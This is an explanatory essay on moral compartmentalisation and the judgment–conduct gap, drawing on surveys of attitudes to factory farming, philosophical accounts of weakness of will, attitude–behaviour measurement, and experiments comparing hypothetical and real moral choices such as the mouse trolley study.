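# Moral compartmentalisation: the gap between moral judgment and conduct

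## What is moral compartmentalisation?

Moral compartmentalisation is a state in which a person holds a moral judgment but does not apply it to a choice, and so acts against it with little or no sense of conflict. It interests psychologists and philosophers because it might explain why people often call an act wrong and do it anyway.

Suppose a woman says, whenever the subject comes up, that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong, but buys it every week. What she says is her *stated judgment*, and the mismatch between that judgment and her shopping is a *judgment–conduct gap*. The term covers any such mismatch, whatever its cause. Compartmentalisation is one explanation for the gap, but her words and purchases alone are not enough to show that it is the right one.

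Exact copies of her are rarer than polls on farming suggest. In Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices*, a 2025 survey by an animal advocacy group, between 71% and 85% of US adults called standard practices such as battery cages unacceptable. The group questioned 1,049 people, according to Sentient's *More Than 71% of Americans Oppose Common Factory Farming Practices*, where the lead author, Andrea Polanco, says that many who disapprove meet "a lot of barriers" when it comes to changing what they do. But to condemn the cage is not yet to condemn buying the egg. Evans and Corichi (2026), in *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 8,937 US adults in which 4% called eating meat morally wrong, 41% called it acceptable and 54% said it was not a moral issue. So many people who object to the farms probably have no stated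 judgment against their own shopping for the shopping to contradict. (Pew did not ask about factory-farmed meat in particular, which more people might well condemn.)

### Judging, predicting and choosing

Even when we consider the right person, we can easily confuse her judgment of the act ("is this wrong?"), her prediction about herself ("would I do it?") and her choice at the counter.

Some experiments on moral dilemmas compare only people's judgments of an act and their predictions of whether they would do it. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, for instance, asked the same people how appropriate it would be to push a stranger off a footbridge to save others, and then whether they would do it, each on a six-point scale. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on such dilemmas, calls answers to the second kind of question moral decisions. In several of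 the studies it covers, American and British participants gave more weight to moral norms when they judged an act than when they said whether they would do it. They also leaned more towards doing nothing when asked what they would do.

That is a real difference, but no participant in these studies actually pushed anyone. A "decision" of this kind is a prediction of one's own conduct, and the shopper's predictions may differ from what she buys as much as her judgments do. She may honestly say that she would give up chicken if she saw inside a broiler shed, yet keep buying it after seeing one. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* describes how researchers stage the dilemmas in simulated surroundings, partly to get slightly closer to actual conduct.

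### Six descriptions of the same shopper

The shopper may simply not mean it. R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher, thought something like this had to be true of most people in her position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains that, for Hare, sincerely judging that one ought to do something means commanding oneself to do it, and anyone who sincerely accepts a command carries it out if able. Someone who says "I ought" and does not act is therefore either unable to act or using "ought" in what Hare called an inverted-commas sense, meaning that most people, or the people whose opinion counts, would say so. If the shopper is using the word this way, she should feel no guilt over the meat, though perhaps some embarrassment at being caught out. She makes her excuses only for other people, and can easily drop the claim if shown the mismatch. But few people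 hold the view she would be repeating. In another wave of Pew's polling, 90% of Americans called it wrong for married people to have an affair, so a person could condemn adultery without thinking about it. With meat at 4%, there is hardly a general opinion for her to repeat, unless her own friends supply one.

Another possibility is that she did mean it but has changed her mind by the time she reaches the shop. *Dynamic complexity of moral motivation* re-examines an experiment by McNamee in which participants could help a distressed person only by disrupting the study. 57% did not help, yet 72% said in an interview afterwards that helping was right, so at least 29% must have failed to do what they later called right. On the traditional reading, these participants acted against their own judgment. *Dynamic complexity* proposes instead that those who did not help judged, at that moment, that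 it was right not to. This may be right, but if the act is the only sign of the momentary judgment, no behaviour could count against the proposal, and a gap between judgment and conduct is ruled out by definition.

A slower version of the same idea has more evidence behind it. David Luban, quoted on the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped, says that in hundreds of experiments people's beliefs moved to fit their conduct "without our noticing that this is going on". On either version, the shopper feels little guilt at the till, and what sound like excuses are by then her honest opinion. If someone pointed out the mismatch, she should say that she no longer thinks the purchase is so bad. The slow version has trouble explaining a woman who has kept calling the purchase wrong for years, since her belief should have changed by now.

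She might also think the purchase wrong but still, on balance, the thing to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Jimmy, who takes the chocolate mousse although he judges a bowl of dry cereal healthier. This isn't puzzling, because "healthier" was not his verdict on the whole choice. "Wrong" might work the same way for the shopper. It would count heavily against buying the meat, but the price of the alternatives, or a child who will eat nothing else, could outweigh it. (Many people would object that "wrong" is already a verdict on the whole choice.) She would then regret what happens to the animals without feeling very guilty herself. She would give the same reasons before and after the purchase, and would deny that her conduct conflicted with her judgment. As a rough check, if she goes on buying the meat after a good, cheap substitute appears, the price was not her reason.

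*Weakness of will*, or *akrasia* in Greek, is knowingly acting against one's own judgment of what is best to do. Donald Davidson, whose 1970 paper shaped the later debate, defined it by three conditions: the person does one thing intentionally, believes she could do another, and judges that the other would be better, all things considered. Philosophers who count this as a failure of rationality appeal to an *enkratic requirement*, a proposed rule that people intend to do what they judge they ought to do. Weakness of will need not involve a visible struggle. J. L. Austin remarked that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse", and gave the example of taking two portions of an ice-cream pudding at a college dinner where each guest was due one.

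Guilt distinguishes the weak-willed shopper. Aristotle, in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, says that the incontinent person (his term for the weak-willed) "is always apt to feel remorse", while someone who pursues the same pleasures on principle is not. The shopper therefore makes few excuses, or does not believe the ones she makes, and if a friend points out the mismatch, she already knows about it.

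Calling the shopper a hypocrite may add nothing. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, divide *moral hypocrisy* into double standards, where people judge others more strictly than themselves, and saying one thing while doing another. The shopper does the latter by stipulation, so in that sense the word only redescribes the gap. A double standard would explain the gap, because she would think buying the meat is wrong for other people but not for her. She would then feel no guilt about buying it, place some blame on a neighbour who did the same, and, if challenged, offer excuses that apply only to her.

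Sun and colleagues have some evidence on how such leniency works. In their first experiment, 150 Chinese students rated the acceptability of their own and other people's misdeeds. A control group rated their own about half a point more acceptable. Students who had to remember strings like "f594jn8" showed almost no bias towards themselves, which the researchers attributed to having too little spare mental capacity to make excuses. Yet students tired out by a colour-naming task favoured themselves by a full point. The difference between the memory-task and colour-naming groups is about three standard deviations, which is enormous for an experiment of this sort, and other teams would have to replicate it before we could conclude much from it.

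In compartmentalisation, the shopper means what she says, hasn't changed her mind, and makes no exception for herself, but at the meat counter she is thinking about dinner. In *Disentangling the meat paradox*, a review of research on conflict over meat, Buttlar and Pauer (2026) argue that people feel the conflict only when the clashing thoughts come to mind together, so it can lie dormant even while they are choosing. Habit helps keep it dormant, as does anything that stops people connecting the meat with the animal. Some philosophers offer a more general account, *fragmentation*, on which a mind stores information in separate bodies, each available for some tasks and not others. On this account, the shopper's judgment would be available for conversation but not for shopping. She should feel no guilt at the time and have no excuses ready, because she has never needed any. Her reaction when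 someone points out the conflict between her judgment and her purchase distinguishes the case, as she is surprised and only then becomes uncomfortable.

Buttlar and Pauer describe a study that found something like that reaction, in which meat eaters felt more torn after recalling their own reasons for and against eating meat. However, the same review reports that 66.8% of meat eaters in a representative German sample said they felt conflicted about meat, and that when researchers questioned people repeatedly during daily life, the conflict arose especially when they were deciding what to eat. Some of this conflict is about health rather than morality, but many shoppers still seem to keep their moral doubts only weakly separate from their purchases, or not separate at all.

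Two other ways of avoiding guilt look much like compartmentalisation from outside. In *moral disengagement*, a term from the psychologist Albert Bandura, people reinterpret an act so that their own standards do not condemn it. Meat eaters do this when they play down the minds of the animals they eat, or when they call meat "nice", "necessary", "normal" and "natural", the stock justifications listed in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*. *Wilful ignorance* is avoiding information that would show one's choice to be wrong. *An Investigation of Meat Eating in Samples from Australia and Germany* describes "strategically ignorant" consumers, who actively ignore bad news about farms. A disengaged shopper considers whether her purchase is wrong but explains the wrong away, while a wilfully ignorant one avoids the facts. A shopper who compartmentalises has both the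 judgment and the facts but does not put them together. These categories are hard to separate in practice. For example, *Perception and Awareness of Animal Welfare Among Residents of Malta* mentions a "willed blindness" among consumers that does not come from any lack of knowledge, which sounds closer to compartmentalisation than to ignorance.

A person can also fit different descriptions over time. In another study that Buttlar and Pauer discuss, meat eaters who felt the clash after a meal at first denied responsibility for the choice. When the feeling returned, they tended to change their attitudes instead. A shopper could go from not noticing the clash, to making excuses, to changing her mind, and a researcher who interviewed her once would see only one stage.

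### Socrates, Aristotle and the clinic

Philosophers doubted that anyone knowingly does wrong long before psychologists studied the question. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates maintains that "no one willingly goes after evil or what he thinks to be evil" (W.R.M. Lamb's 1924 translation). His listeners grant that the pleasant is good and the painful bad, so choosing well means measuring pleasures and pains against each other, near ones against distant ones. Someone who seems to give in to pleasure against his better knowledge has measured badly, and what people call being overcome by pleasure is ignorance. On this view, the shopper does not really know that the meat is the worse choice; she overestimates the pleasure of tonight's dinner because it is near. The argument depends heavily on the premise that the pleasant is good. It also concerns which option is better for the chooser, which is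 not obviously the same question as which option is morally wrong.

Aristotle reports Socrates' claim in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* and objects that it "plainly contradicts the observed facts", but his own solution, a chapter later, keeps more of it than this objection suggests. He distinguishes two senses of "know", because a person can have knowledge without using it. Acting on a rule also takes two thoughts, a universal one (dry food is good for people) and a particular one (this food is dry). Someone who has both but uses only the universal one will not act on the rule. On this account, the shopper uses her knowledge that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong, but not her knowledge that this meat is factory-farmed. Her ability to recite the rule proves little, since Aristotle says that drunk men can recite Empedocles and that what people in this state say means no more than an actor's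 lines.

Aristotle's account of the man who has knowledge but fails to use it comes closer to compartmentalisation than any other ancient text, but the fit is only partial. Passion keeps this man from using his knowledge by putting him in a condition like sleep, madness or drunkenness, and he is sorry afterwards. This description barely fits someone who goes against their moral judgment while doing a weekly shop from a list.

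Compartmentalisation also has a clinical sense, in which it is a defence: a person keeps conflicting thoughts or feelings apart to avoid the distress of having them together. Freud described a related defence called isolation, in which someone begins a train of thought, pauses, and moves to another subject, so that the unwelcome thought stays unconnected to others. Moral compartmentalisation need not protect a person from distress in this way. The shopper may keep judgment and purchase apart because connecting them would hurt, or may never have connected them at all. The division can also follow social roles, as Alasdair MacIntyre argued. Rozuel (2011) argues the same in *The Moral Threat of Compartmentalization* about people who plead that they were only fulfilling the obligations of their job.

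### Two senses of "morality must guide action"

The shopper also matters to philosophers because many of them hold that morality must guide action, which can mean that a moral judgment should move the person who makes it. *Motivational internalism* is the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation to act on it, and *externalism* denies this. The usual test case is the *amoralist*, a real or imagined person who sincerely judges acts wrong and is not moved at all. The shopper is not clearly an amoralist, because she may have some motivation, which is all that internalism requires. Her motivation may be outweighed by other motives, or stay inactive until someone reminds her of it.

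It can also mean that people should be able to use a moral theory to make choices. Defenders of demanding theories often answer by separating a *criterion of rightness*, which states what makes acts right, from a *decision procedure*, the method people should use to choose. A theory on which the purchase is wrong could then be correct as a criterion even if hardly anyone at a meat counter could use it to decide what to buy.

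## How is the gap measured, and when is it only apparent?

Researchers can measure the gap between judgment and conduct in two ways. They can compare people who condemn an act with people who don't, and see whether the condemners do it less. The result is usually a correlation, a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means that knowing someone's judgment doesn't help predict what she does. Or they can look only at the people who condemn the act and calculate the rate at which they do it anyway. A strong correlation does not guarantee a low rate, as the invented figures below show.

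| Act | Of 100 people who condemn it, number who do it | Of 100 people who don't condemn it, number who do it | Correlation between condemning and abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying factory-farmed meat | 60 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Buying it, in a town where some people dislike meat | 60 | 80 | 0.22 |
| Shoplifting | 5 | 8 | 0.06 |

The correlation of 0.50 is large by psychologists' usual convention, yet most of the people who condemn the purchase still make it. For shoplifting, the correlation is close to zero, even though 95% of the people who condemn it don't do it. Hardly anyone shoplifts, whether or not they condemn it, so the two groups' conduct differs little.

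Correlations also fall for reasons unconnected with anyone's failings, as in the town example. The people there who condemn eating meat behave exactly as before, but 20 people with no moral objection now avoid meat because they don't like it, and the correlation drops by more than half. Kaiser and Brüggemann (2025), in *Uncovering the relevance of reasons for behavior*, make a similar point about environmental protection as a reason for riding a bike. People have many reasons for doing or not doing the same thing, so one reason can matter a great deal to those who have it and still explain little of the variation across everybody.

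Neither number is enough alone. A rate of 60% sounds damning until one learns that everyone else is at 100%, in which case the judgment seems to go with a good deal of restraint. (It might not cause the restraint, of course. People who already dislike meat may find it easier to condemn.)

### Hotels, classrooms and a pessimistic review

The result that made the gap famous was closer to a rate than a correlation. In the early 1930s the American sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a Chinese couple, when prejudice against Asians was common and open. Of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited, only one refused them. Six months later LaPiere wrote to ask the same places whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that answered, 118 said they would not.

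LaPiere's study is weaker evidence about moral judgment than its reputation suggests. Nearly half the establishments never replied, and the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. The replies were also predictions about future guests, and a hotelier could predict a refusal without thinking it right. The mismatch also ran in the opposite direction from the meat shopper's, since the hoteliers treated the couple better than their replies suggested. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later readers misunderstood LaPiere's point. He took an attitude to be a tendency to act in a certain way, and he meant the study as a warning that a questionnaire may not measure that tendency.

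In work published from 1928, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave more than 10,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal when the children thought nobody could find out. In one kind of test, the researchers secretly copied the children's answers, handed the papers back for the children to mark themselves, and then checked whether any answers had changed. Children who cheated on one kind of test were only somewhat more likely to cheat on another kind, with correlations averaging about 0.23.

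That number compares acts with other acts, so it doesn't measure the gap between judgment and conduct, but it does limit how well any judgment could predict conduct. If a child's honesty in marking a spelling test is a poor predictor of her honesty in a party game, then her opinion of cheating, which is the same on both days, can't predict both very well. If an opinion correlated equally with each of a large number of such tests, that correlation could be no higher than about 0.48, the square root of 0.23.

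In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies that compared people's attitudes with their behaviour, on subjects from ethnic minorities to jobs and breastfeeding. A few found correlations as high as 0.60, but most were low and some were close to zero. Wicker concluded that attitudes were more likely to have little or no relation to what people did than a close one.

### Matching the judgment to the act

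Much of that pessimism came from comparing attitudes with acts they didn't match. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, pointed out that any act has a target, an action, a context and a time. For example, a woman buys (action) a chicken (target) at her usual supermarket (context) on Friday (time). An attitude can specify all four elements or hardly any. Ajzen and Fishbein's *compatibility principle* is that an attitude predicts an act well only when the two match on these elements. In the studies they reviewed, attitudes and acts were strongly related only when at least the target and the action matched.

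By this test, polls on battery cages can't measure hypocrisy among egg buyers, because pollsters ask about the farmer's action, not the shopper's. LaPiere's comparison had the same defect, because he wrote to ask about a whole category of people, while the hoteliers had met two particular guests who were already at the desk with an American companion. In such cases the gap is only apparent, at least until someone asks about the act itself.

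A general judgment does better at predicting a general pattern of conduct. Any single purchase depends on accidents: the shop has run out of lentils, or a friend is coming who only eats steak. Over many purchases these accidents tend to cancel out, and whatever steady influence the judgment has becomes easier to see. If a judgment correlates at *r* with each single act, and the acts correlate at *c* with one another, its correlation with the average of *k* acts is

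*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*).

If moral judgment correlates only weakly with a single act (*r* = 0.20), and single acts correlate with each other at *c* = 0.23, the figure for the schoolchildren, then the correlation between judgment and conduct rises to 0.36 when conduct is averaged over ten acts and to 0.40 over fifty. Averaging corrects for the way single acts understate the correlation, but it doesn't change how often people act against their judgment. A woman who condemns buying meat and buys it on six shopping trips out of ten has still gone against her judgment six times, however well her opinions predict her yearly total.

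Current figures are somewhat higher than Wicker's. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, combined meta-analyses of studies that measured attitudes first and behaviour later. Across 426 studies, the average correlation was 0.30. If half of a group condemn an act and half of the group do it, a correlation of 0.30 means that 35% of the condemners do it, compared with 65% of the others. With other proportions, the same correlation would mean quite different rates, so the meta-analyses don't show how many people break their own standards.

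These figures also can't be assumed to hold for moral judgment. Attitudes are usually measured by asking people to rate their own behaviour overall, such as whether "my avoiding red meat" is bad or good. Someone could rate avoiding meat as bad for her overall and still think that eating it is wrong. The kind of rating matters too. Conner and Norman report a correlation of 0.30 for ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant an act is, but only 0.19 for ratings of how useful or harmful it is. A moral judgment is neither kind of rating, so its correlation could be higher or lower.

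When researchers take past behaviour into account, the link between attitudes and behaviour falls from 0.30 to 0.14, a figure based on 239 studies. Much of the original link therefore comes from people who carry on as before and whose attitudes already fit what they do. This would be expected if habits and opinions shape each other, and it means that a person's attitude is a rather poor guide to whether she will change her behaviour.

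The connection between judgment and conduct can also fail in two places. Attitudes correlate at 0.51 with intentions, and intentions at 0.42 with later behaviour, so a person may never form the intention that her judgment supports, or she may form it and not carry it out. Only the first failure breaks the enkratic requirement, which is about intentions, so someone who sincerely means to buy the lentils but forgets has not broken it.

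*Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006), a meta-analysis covering 4,598 participants, found that attitudes correlated more strongly with behaviour when they were easy to recall and stable over time. Attitudes were easier to recall when people had direct experience of the thing in question or had reported their attitude often. This seems hard to reconcile with the case of the woman who condemns factory-farmed meat whenever the subject comes up but still buys it, because repeating her judgment should make it easier to recall. Compartmentalisation would have to mean that she recalls it much more easily at dinner parties than in shops.

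### Campbell's objection

Suppose someone says that buying this particular chicken is wrong, and then buys it. In 1963 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that even this need not be an inconsistency, because saying is easier than doing. On this view, condemning the purchase and refusing to make it both express a single disposition, and someone with a moderate amount of it will condemn the purchase but still make it.

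LaPiere's hoteliers fit this well. Writing "no" in reply to a letter takes no courage, but turning away a polite Chinese couple at the desk means an unpleasant scene. A mildly prejudiced hotelier would therefore refuse by letter but accept the couple in person. A hotelier would be truly inconsistent if he welcomed Chinese guests by letter and then turned them away at the door.

Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, explain how Campbell hoped to measure such a disposition. The idea was to rank acts by what they cost, in money, effort or disapproval, and see how far up the ranking each person gets, much as a mathematics test runs from addition to integration. Campbell first proposed a strict version, known as a Guttman scale, in which anyone who does a hard thing also does every easier one. Real people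 are messier than that. Kaiser and colleagues therefore replaced it with the Rasch model, which only makes the easier acts more probable:

P = exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ))

Henn, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Spillover in Sustainable Consumer Behavior*, write the same model as ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − δ, where P is the probability that a person performs an act, θ is her commitment to the goal, and δ is the difficulty of the act. P therefore depends only on the difference between commitment and difficulty. When the two are equal, P is 0.50, so she is more likely than not to act only if her commitment is greater than the difficulty.

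If the shopper has a commitment of θ = 1 and condemning the purchase is easy, say δ = −1, the difference is 2 and the probability that she condemns it is exp(2)/(1 + exp(2)), or about 0.88. Abstaining is harder, say δ = 1.5, so the difference is −0.5 and the probability that she abstains is about 0.38. She will probably condemn the meat and probably buy it, with the same commitment throughout. Her chance of abstaining would rise to 0.62 if her commitment rose to 2, or if it stayed at 1 and a better substitute lowered the difficulty to 0.5. A researcher who saw only that she had stopped buying meat could not tell which had happened.

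The model also makes a testable prediction. With these difficulties, people who condemn the purchase but make it should outnumber people who abstain without condemning it by exp(2.5), or about 12 to 1, at every level of commitment. This relies on the model's usual assumption that nothing besides commitment links condemning and abstaining. The prediction would fail in a town full of people who simply dislike meat, because their abstaining has nothing to do with a commitment to animals.

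Some evidence suggests that conduct is orderly in this way. Kaiser and Wilson applied the model to a survey of 2,257 people before the 1984 US presidential election, using 44 questions about what respondents thought and felt about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. The resulting scale raised the probability of correctly telling Reagan voters from Mondale voters from 0.58 to 0.87. That is impressive, but voting for one candidate is about as hard as voting for the other, so this is a much easier case for the theory than one in which acting on a conviction means giving up something every day.

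Henn and colleagues tested acts that differ in difficulty. They followed 81 customers of a retail company who took part in an eight-month programme to promote sustainable living, and 152 who did not. Commitment to environmental protection rose only among the participants, and their green behaviours became more likely in roughly the pattern the model predicts. The experiment was not fully randomised, and the researchers describe their measure of commitment as ad hoc.

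An older worry is that the approach is circular. If researchers infer a woman's commitment from the fact that she abstains, they can't then explain her abstaining by her commitment, as even Campbell recognised. Kaiser and Wilson respond by estimating commitment from one set of responses and using it to predict others. In their election example, they estimated it from opinions given before the election and used it to predict votes reported afterwards. Difficulty raises a similar worry, since the model estimates how hard an act is from how few people do it. Kaiser and Wilson therefore say that researchers should have grounds for ranking the acts before they look at the data, although their own election example had no such ranking.

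### Orderly, but still a breach

If the model is correct about the shopper, her behaviour is predictable, but that doesn't make it consistent with her judgment. A pupil who can add but not integrate isn't inconsistent, because getting a sum right doesn't commit her to anything about calculus. But the shopper has said that *this purchase* is wrong. If she meant it, she has done something she believes she shouldn't, even if people with her level of commitment usually do the same.

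Campbell's objection is much stronger when the attitude is general. Caring about animals comes in degrees, and a person who says she cares can sign a petition and do nothing more without contradicting herself. Kaiser, Kibbe and Hentschke (2021), in *Offsetting behavioral costs with personal attitude*, suggest that the attitude–behaviour gap might partly come from ignoring how demanding different acts are, which seems right for general attitudes. Extending the point to "buying this is wrong" would require treating that statement as another measure of how much the speaker cares. Some people probably do mean it that way. Others are judging the act itself, and for them the gap is real even if the Rasch model predicts its size exactly.

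The model also uses one number for very different obstacles. Abstaining might have a difficulty of 1.5 because the only shop within reach sells nothing else that her child can eat, or because she likes roast chicken. Many people would accept the first as an excuse but not the second. But δ is 1.5 in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether she has a good excuse.

Still, Campbell's idea is useful for anyone looking for compartmentalisation, because it shows which mismatches cost doesn't easily explain. Imagine a man who gives up his Saturdays to protest outside a poultry farm, and then buys eggs from caged hens when free-range ones are next to them at the same price. He does the hard thing and skips the easy one. Weak commitment is a poor explanation of that, and it looks more like a judgment that he applies in one place and not in another. (He might also just not read labels.)

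### Flattering answers

All of these measures depend on knowing what people do, and researchers often find out by asking them. But claiming to behave well is fairly easy. Kaiser and Wilson place it between expressing approval and complying, so saying "I don't buy it" is harder than saying "it's wrong to buy it" but easier than not buying it. Saying what one would do in a hypothetical situation, with nothing at stake, may be even easier.

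Flattering answers can make the gap look smaller or larger than it is. Of the 100 condemners in the table, 60 buy factory-farmed meat. If 20 of these buyers tell an interviewer that they don't, the apparent rate falls from 60% to 40%, the correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.65, and the gap looks smaller. If instead everyone is honest about their shopping, but 20 of the people who see nothing wrong with buying the meat say that it's wrong, to please the interviewer, there are 120 apparent condemners, of whom 80 buy the meat. The rate rises to 67% and the correlation falls to 0.41, because 20 people appear to violate a standard they don't hold.

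A study that relies on self-reports for both judgment and conduct can have both errors, and they won't necessarily cancel out. Some respondents may also adjust one answer to fit the other to avoid looking inconsistent. Conner and Norman see a subtler problem with the figure of 0.14, which is that reports of past and later behaviour usually come from the same kind of question. This can make the two look more alike than they are and leave too little for attitudes to explain.

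How serious misreporting is depends on the act. In Kaiser and Wilson's election data, 58% of respondents favoured Reagan, who won about 59% of the national vote, so either few people misreported their choice or the false answers balanced out. Voting for either candidate carried little shame. People have more reason to misreport cheating, or eating meat when they have just condemned it.

The obvious remedy is to check what people did. LaPiere stood at the hotel desk, Hartshorne and May kept copies of the children's papers, and researchers who surveyed ethics professors compared some of their answers with records. But records can be incomplete. A supermarket loyalty card, for example, will show the chicken a shopper bought but not the burger a friend bought her.

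## Do people choose as they say they would when the stakes are real?

Saying what one would do has no consequences, so several groups of researchers have set up the same choice twice, once hypothetically and once with real money or pain at stake. People often choose differently from how they say they would, though not always more selfishly. But most of these experiments asked people what they would do, not what was right, so they are weaker evidence about moral judgment than their reputation suggests.

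### Paying to spare someone pain

The best-known comparison comes from FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*. They gave each of 20 volunteers in Cambridge £20 and told them that another person was due to receive 20 painful electric shocks. Before each shock, the volunteer could spend up to £1 to weaken it, and the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, the volunteers pressed a button that multiplied their remaining money by a random number between one and ten, so someone who paid nothing could go home with up to £200.

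The person receiving the shocks was working with the researchers, and the video shown after each choice was an old recording. But the volunteers had met this person, seen the shock machine and felt a mild shock themselves. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four other people who had serious doubts about the set-up.

The 20 volunteers kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said they would keep £1.53 on average. The researchers also asked 88 other people to predict how the real and imagined versions would differ, and 74% thought people would inflict less harm when the shocks were real.

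One explanation is that a rule against hurting people is as easy to apply in imagination as in life, while imaginary money is not very tempting. FeldmanHall and colleagues tested this in a second study with three additional imaginary versions of the experiment, each closer to the real one. In the first, 63 people read a fuller description, and in the second, 18 people worked through all 20 choices on a computer. In the third, 15 people did everything the original volunteers had done, including meeting the other person and feeling the sample shock, except that they had no money, saw no video and knew the shocks were imaginary.

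People kept more at each step, and the last group kept almost the same amount as the volunteers with real money. Real money therefore can't fully explain the difference between £1.53 and £12.52, because the last group had none either. People seem able to say fairly accurately what they would do in this situation, provided they imagine it in enough detail and make the choices one by one.

The way people answered probably mattered too. Those given the short description were asked whether they would spend the £20 to stop the shocks or keep it, which is close to a yes-or-no question. If two of the 26 people kept everything and the other 24 kept nothing, the average amount kept would be £1.54, with a standard deviation of 5.43. FeldmanHall and colleagues report £1.53 and 5.43, so it looks as if nobody in this group split the money. Volunteers in the real task used a sliding scale 20 times and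 spent, on average, about 37p of each available pound. Some people who would say "I'd pay" to a yes-or-no question might have paid only part of the money if offered a scale.

The groups were also small, which is another reason for caution. They consisted of different people, so the results cannot show whether any individual acted differently from how they had said they would. The volunteers in the real task had signed up for a study of economic decisions, while the readers imagined taking part in a psychology experiment. A higher proportion of the readers were women, but the difference in choices remained when the researchers adjusted for this.

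The main problem with using these results as evidence of a gap between moral judgment and conduct is that nobody was asked whether keeping the money was wrong. Most of the readers may well have thought it was. But someone can also turn down £20 in imagination because she expects to feel awful watching the shocks, and then find in practice that she can bear it. She has predicted her own behaviour badly, but she may not have acted against any moral judgment.

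### One mouse or five

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a version with mice. A student at Ghent University entered a room with two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter explained that the five would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse was shocked.

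Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button. Of 83 others who only imagined the situation, 66% said they would. So the students were more willing to reduce the total amount of pain when the choice was real. It's hard to see this as giving in to temptation, since they gained nothing from pressing.

All the students had also rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one to save more in ten imaginary dilemmas. Among those who imagined the mice, students with higher ratings were more likely to say they would press the button (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no connection). Among those who faced the cages, the odds ratio was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. Students with higher ratings did feel less doubt and discomfort about what they had done, but Bostyn and colleagues concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas "has little predictive value for actual behavior".

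Four groups of critics replied in 2019. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that one significant result and one non-significant result don't show that the two differ significantly, and they found no significant difference when they tested for it directly. That fits the reported figures, which imply a 95% confidence interval for the real version of roughly 0.7 to 2.7, a range that includes 2.14. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the experiment was far too small for this test, but still thought it more likely that hypothetical answers predict hypothetical choices better than they predict real ones.

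Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data by subtracting each student's rating of one option in a dilemma from their rating of the other, since anyone facing the cages has to choose between the two. This gave an odds ratio of 1.56 for the real choice, just short of statistical significance. Bostyn and Roets objected that subtracting the ratings is unsound because they measure separate things and vary by different amounts. Either way, the experiment can't rule out a moderate connection between the ratings and the real choice.

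Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) raised the most important objection here, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*. The students who imagined the mice were asked to predict their own behaviour ("Would you press the button?"), but nobody asked them whether pressing it was right. The only moral judgments in the study were about other acts in other dilemmas, and by Ajzen and Fishbein's compatibility principle, those should predict pressing this button rather poorly. Bostyn and Roets answered Colman and colleagues on several other points, but mentioned judgments of appropriateness only as something the two teams might study together.

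Colman and colleagues also doubted that the students had believed in the shocks. According to the 2018 paper, the students said afterwards that they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock was coming, though only 12 had been certain and most had felt very uncomfortable. Bostyn and Roets replied that leaving out the most sceptical students didn't change the results. The findings therefore don't depend on a few disbelievers, but this check can't show what students would have done if they had been sure the mice would suffer, because most of them weren't sure.

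In the fourth reply, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defended hypothetical dilemmas on other grounds. They argued that people will rarely face a choice like this but will often judge others who do, so their judgments are worth studying even if they don't match conduct. This seems right, but it leaves open whether people's judgments guide their own conduct.

Real stakes do not always make people more willing to sacrifice one to spare several. In an earlier experiment that Colman and colleagues describe, participants could stop five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal instead. When the meals were real, 80% of British and 49% of Chinese participants did so, compared with 91% and 73% who said they would when the meals were imaginary. Bostyn and Roets think their own result may differ because the kind of harm was different. The meals were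 extra food that the children would not have had without the experiment, and the loss would come weeks later on another continent, whereas the mice in Bostyn and Roets's experiment were in the room.

### Real shocks and a second round

In 2018 the Ghent team explained that they used mice because human victims would have to consent, and a trolley problem with willing victims is not quite the same problem. They later ran the experiment with people anyway. In the two experiments in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025), 794 participants faced three people wired up for electric shocks. Two of the three would receive a real, painful shock unless the participant redirected it to the third.

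The participants had answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas beforehand, two weeks earlier according to Bostyn's essay *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. The research paper says these answers "moderately predict" what people did, while the essay calls the connection "only very modest". Both describe the same result, which probably means that people who approved of sacrificing one person in the hypothetical dilemmas were somewhat more likely to do it in the laboratory, with many exceptions.

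That is still better than the mouse study suggested. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) calls the mouse results mixed, citing critics and a 2025 replication by Bostyn's group. The newer study is the stronger evidence that hypothetical answers carry some information about real choices, because it had several times as many participants and the dilemma put people at stake instead of mice.

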